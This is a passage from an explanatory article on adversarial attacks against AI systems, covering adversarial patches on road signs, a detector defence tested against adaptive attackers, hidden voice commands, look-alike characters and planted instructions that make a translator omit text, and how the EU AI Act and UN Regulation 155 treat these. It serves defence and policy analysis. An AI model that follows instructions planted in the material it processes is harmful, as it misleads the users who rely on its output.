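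The researchers also tested attackers who knew the defence. These attackers can't predict AdROD's random numbers, but they can generate their own detectors and search for one patch that fools many of them. Attackers with access to the network that generates the detectors had a best success rate of 25.7 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for attackers who knew only the ordinary detector. Attackers who also tried to make the detectors agree, so that AdROD would not notice the attack, did worse.

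These results are encouraging, but one of them resembles the warning signs from 2018. When the attackers searched across ten sample detectors instead of two, their success rate fell from 25.7 to 15.3 percent, although more samples should have given them a better picture of the defence. The new patches also fooled the ordinary detector only 22 percent of the time, down from 62. Wu and colleagues explain that one patch can't easily fool so many detectors at once. Another possibility is that the search stopped too early, as it had in the defence that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to zero. The 25.7 percent is therefore the success rate of the best attack so far, and outsiders may find a better one.

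AdROD processes 5.4 images a second on a small car computer, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary detector. AdROD-II runs at nearly full speed until it suspects an attack, then averages 13.9 images a second. In a simulated approach to a patched stop sign, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 kilometres per hour, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one at 40. AdROD-II can't help if the patch hides the sign from the start, because it suspects an attack only when a sign it has already detected disappears. Neither version defends against appearing attacks, which are the easier kind to carry out against cars that remember signs.

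### Safeguards in the product

Radar or lidar can detect an obstacle that a patch hides from the camera, but how much this helps depends on how the car combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose the radar and lidar each independently miss one obstacle in 100. With the camera blinded, a car that brakes only when two of the three sensors detect an obstacle, as in Mobileye's example, misses about 2 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 if any one sensor can trigger braking.

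A car that brakes when any sensor reports an obstacle will brake unnecessarily more often than one that requires two sensors to agree. If three sensors each independently report a false obstacle in one check out of 10,000, the car brakes wrongly about 3 times in 10,000 checks under the any-sensor rule and about 3 times in 100 million under the two-sensor rule. Neither rule helps with the wording of a sign. A map can show that a speed limit sign is missing or altered, but it may be out of date, and it shouldn't override a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

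A speaker check compares a voice with a recording of the owner. It can stop a television or a stranger from opening the garage, but a good copy of the owner's voice may pass, and so may a perturbation added while the owner is talking. A liveness check looks for signs that the sound came from a person rather than a loudspeaker. It can stop a replayed command, but it doesn't help when a user asks an assistant to summarise a recording, because legitimate input is also recorded in that case.

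Each check sometimes rejects the owner. If each wrongly rejects 3 percent of genuine commands, independently of the other, together they reject about 6 percent, or more than one a day for someone who gives 20 commands a day. People whose voices change because of illness may be rejected more often.

**Confirmation.** An assistant that asks before it sends an email or unlocks a door can stop a hidden command that the recogniser has accepted. A spoken "yes" is a weak confirmation because the attacker can hide that too, so a tap on the owner's phone is safer. Confirmation doesn't stop an assistant from giving a false summary or wrongly refusing a request, since neither involves an action to approve. It also takes time, and people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the prompts. Developers can reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, or for inputs flagged by a detector like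 the one that caught most AudioHijack recordings.

Removing invisible characters and replacing look-alikes before translation takes almost no time and stops most attacks that rely on them, but it doesn't stop attacks that use misspellings, planted training examples or plain instructions. The software needs a table of look-alikes as well as standard Unicode normalisation, which keeps the Cyrillic "a" distinct from the Latin one. Removing every invisible character would damage text in some Indian scripts and in Persian, which uses one of these characters inside ordinary words.

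Quality estimation uses a second network to score translations without a human reference, and the product can withhold or flag those that score worst. This works best for garbled or incomplete output. A fluent translation that omits a "not" may still score well, and an attacker can try to fool the scoring network too.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 translated sentences are dangerous, and the software flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If these include 12 of the dangerous ones, somebody has to check 88 harmless sentences, and 8 dangerous ones still reach readers. The scores are also likely to be least reliable in languages with little training data, where dangerous errors are more common.

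**Human review.** A person who reads both languages can catch a reversed instruction in a translation, and a doctor who remembers the visit can catch an invented symptom in a transcript. But reviewers may not notice that the software left out a sentence, or may trust a fluent draft too much. Review also takes staff time and delays the result, which makes it impractical for live conversation or for object detection in a car. Reviewing transcripts works much better if the clinic has kept the audio.

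The part of a product that reads a letter, web page or recording doesn't need permission to send email. If the surrounding software allows only actions that the user asked for, an instruction in that material can't trigger any other action, even if the model attempts it. This is more reliable than telling the model to ignore such instructions, because the limit doesn't depend on how the model responds to them.

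Limiting a system's ability to act on instructions found in its data doesn't protect the content of its output. A translator with no tools can still follow an instruction in a document to leave out the section on fees. The limit also makes the product less useful to someone who wants the assistant to carry out requests in a colleague's message. Training the model itself to resist misleading input has a similar drawback, since translation models that learned to resist wrong dictionary meanings also made less use of correct ones. Developers of driving systems have less freedom to impose such limits, because a car must obey genuine road signs, which are instructions found in data.

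### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, refers to adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved partly through backups.

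Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specifically require adaptive tests. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. Providers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. Duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, will now start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will start on 2 August 2028.

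Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its intended use. Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in a crowd, and safety components in road traffic management, but not object detection, speech recognition or translation as such. A camera that only detects people or reads number plates does not clearly fall under either of the listed uses.

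Cars are also largely exempt from Article 15, because Article 2 of the Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act's requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

### Cars under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of vehicles, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers need a certificate for their security management, which is valid for at most three years. They must assess and address the risks to each vehicle type, monitor attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The United States does not use this approval system, so the regulation does not apply to cars sold only there.

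Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, such as false messages sent to the car and tampered software updates. It does not name adversarial examples or altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a patch that published research has shown to work. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign is not such a threat, while an authority could reply that it disrupts a function of the car.

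The regulation does not require a test with a patched sign, so the result depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and how closely the authority examines it. The regulation could also cover a built-in voice assistant that controls parts of the car. It deals only with attacks, so other safety rules cover accidents such as a camera failing in sun glare.

### Speech and translation under the AI Act

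Speech recognition comes under Article 15 when it is part of a listed use. Annex III lists systems that evaluate job candidates and systems that classify emergency calls, so a recogniser built into either would have to comply. Medical scribe software could also qualify if EU law classes it as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but software that only transcribes would generally not qualify. Court transcription may also be exempt, because the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude purely administrative support for judges.

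Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not normally apply to home assistants, meeting summaries or ordinary captions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, covers smart home assistants, but it requires general product security and does not name adversarial examples.

The EU AI Act covers translation less than the other two tasks. Annex III includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, but the Act exempts some tools that only prepare material for a decision, and Recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example. These tools are exempt because they are thought to have little effect on the decision, but a single mistranslated pronoun can make an applicant look dishonest. A provider that relies on the exemption must document why its system is not high-risk. Article 15 doesn't apply if the applicant's own helper uses a public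 translator.

The same is true of automatic translation on a traveller's phone or a social network. If police use a public translator to read a suspect's post, that alone doesn't make the translator a high-risk system, because its provider didn't intend it for that purpose. But an organisation that repurposes a system for a listed use can take on the provider's duties.

Providers of the largest general models, some of which now power translation services, have separate duties under Article 55, including adversarial testing. Those tests target large-scale risks and could easily miss an instruction that removes one paragraph from a letter. The American rule on human review has no requirement about attacks, but it protects discharge instructions more directly than Article 15 does.
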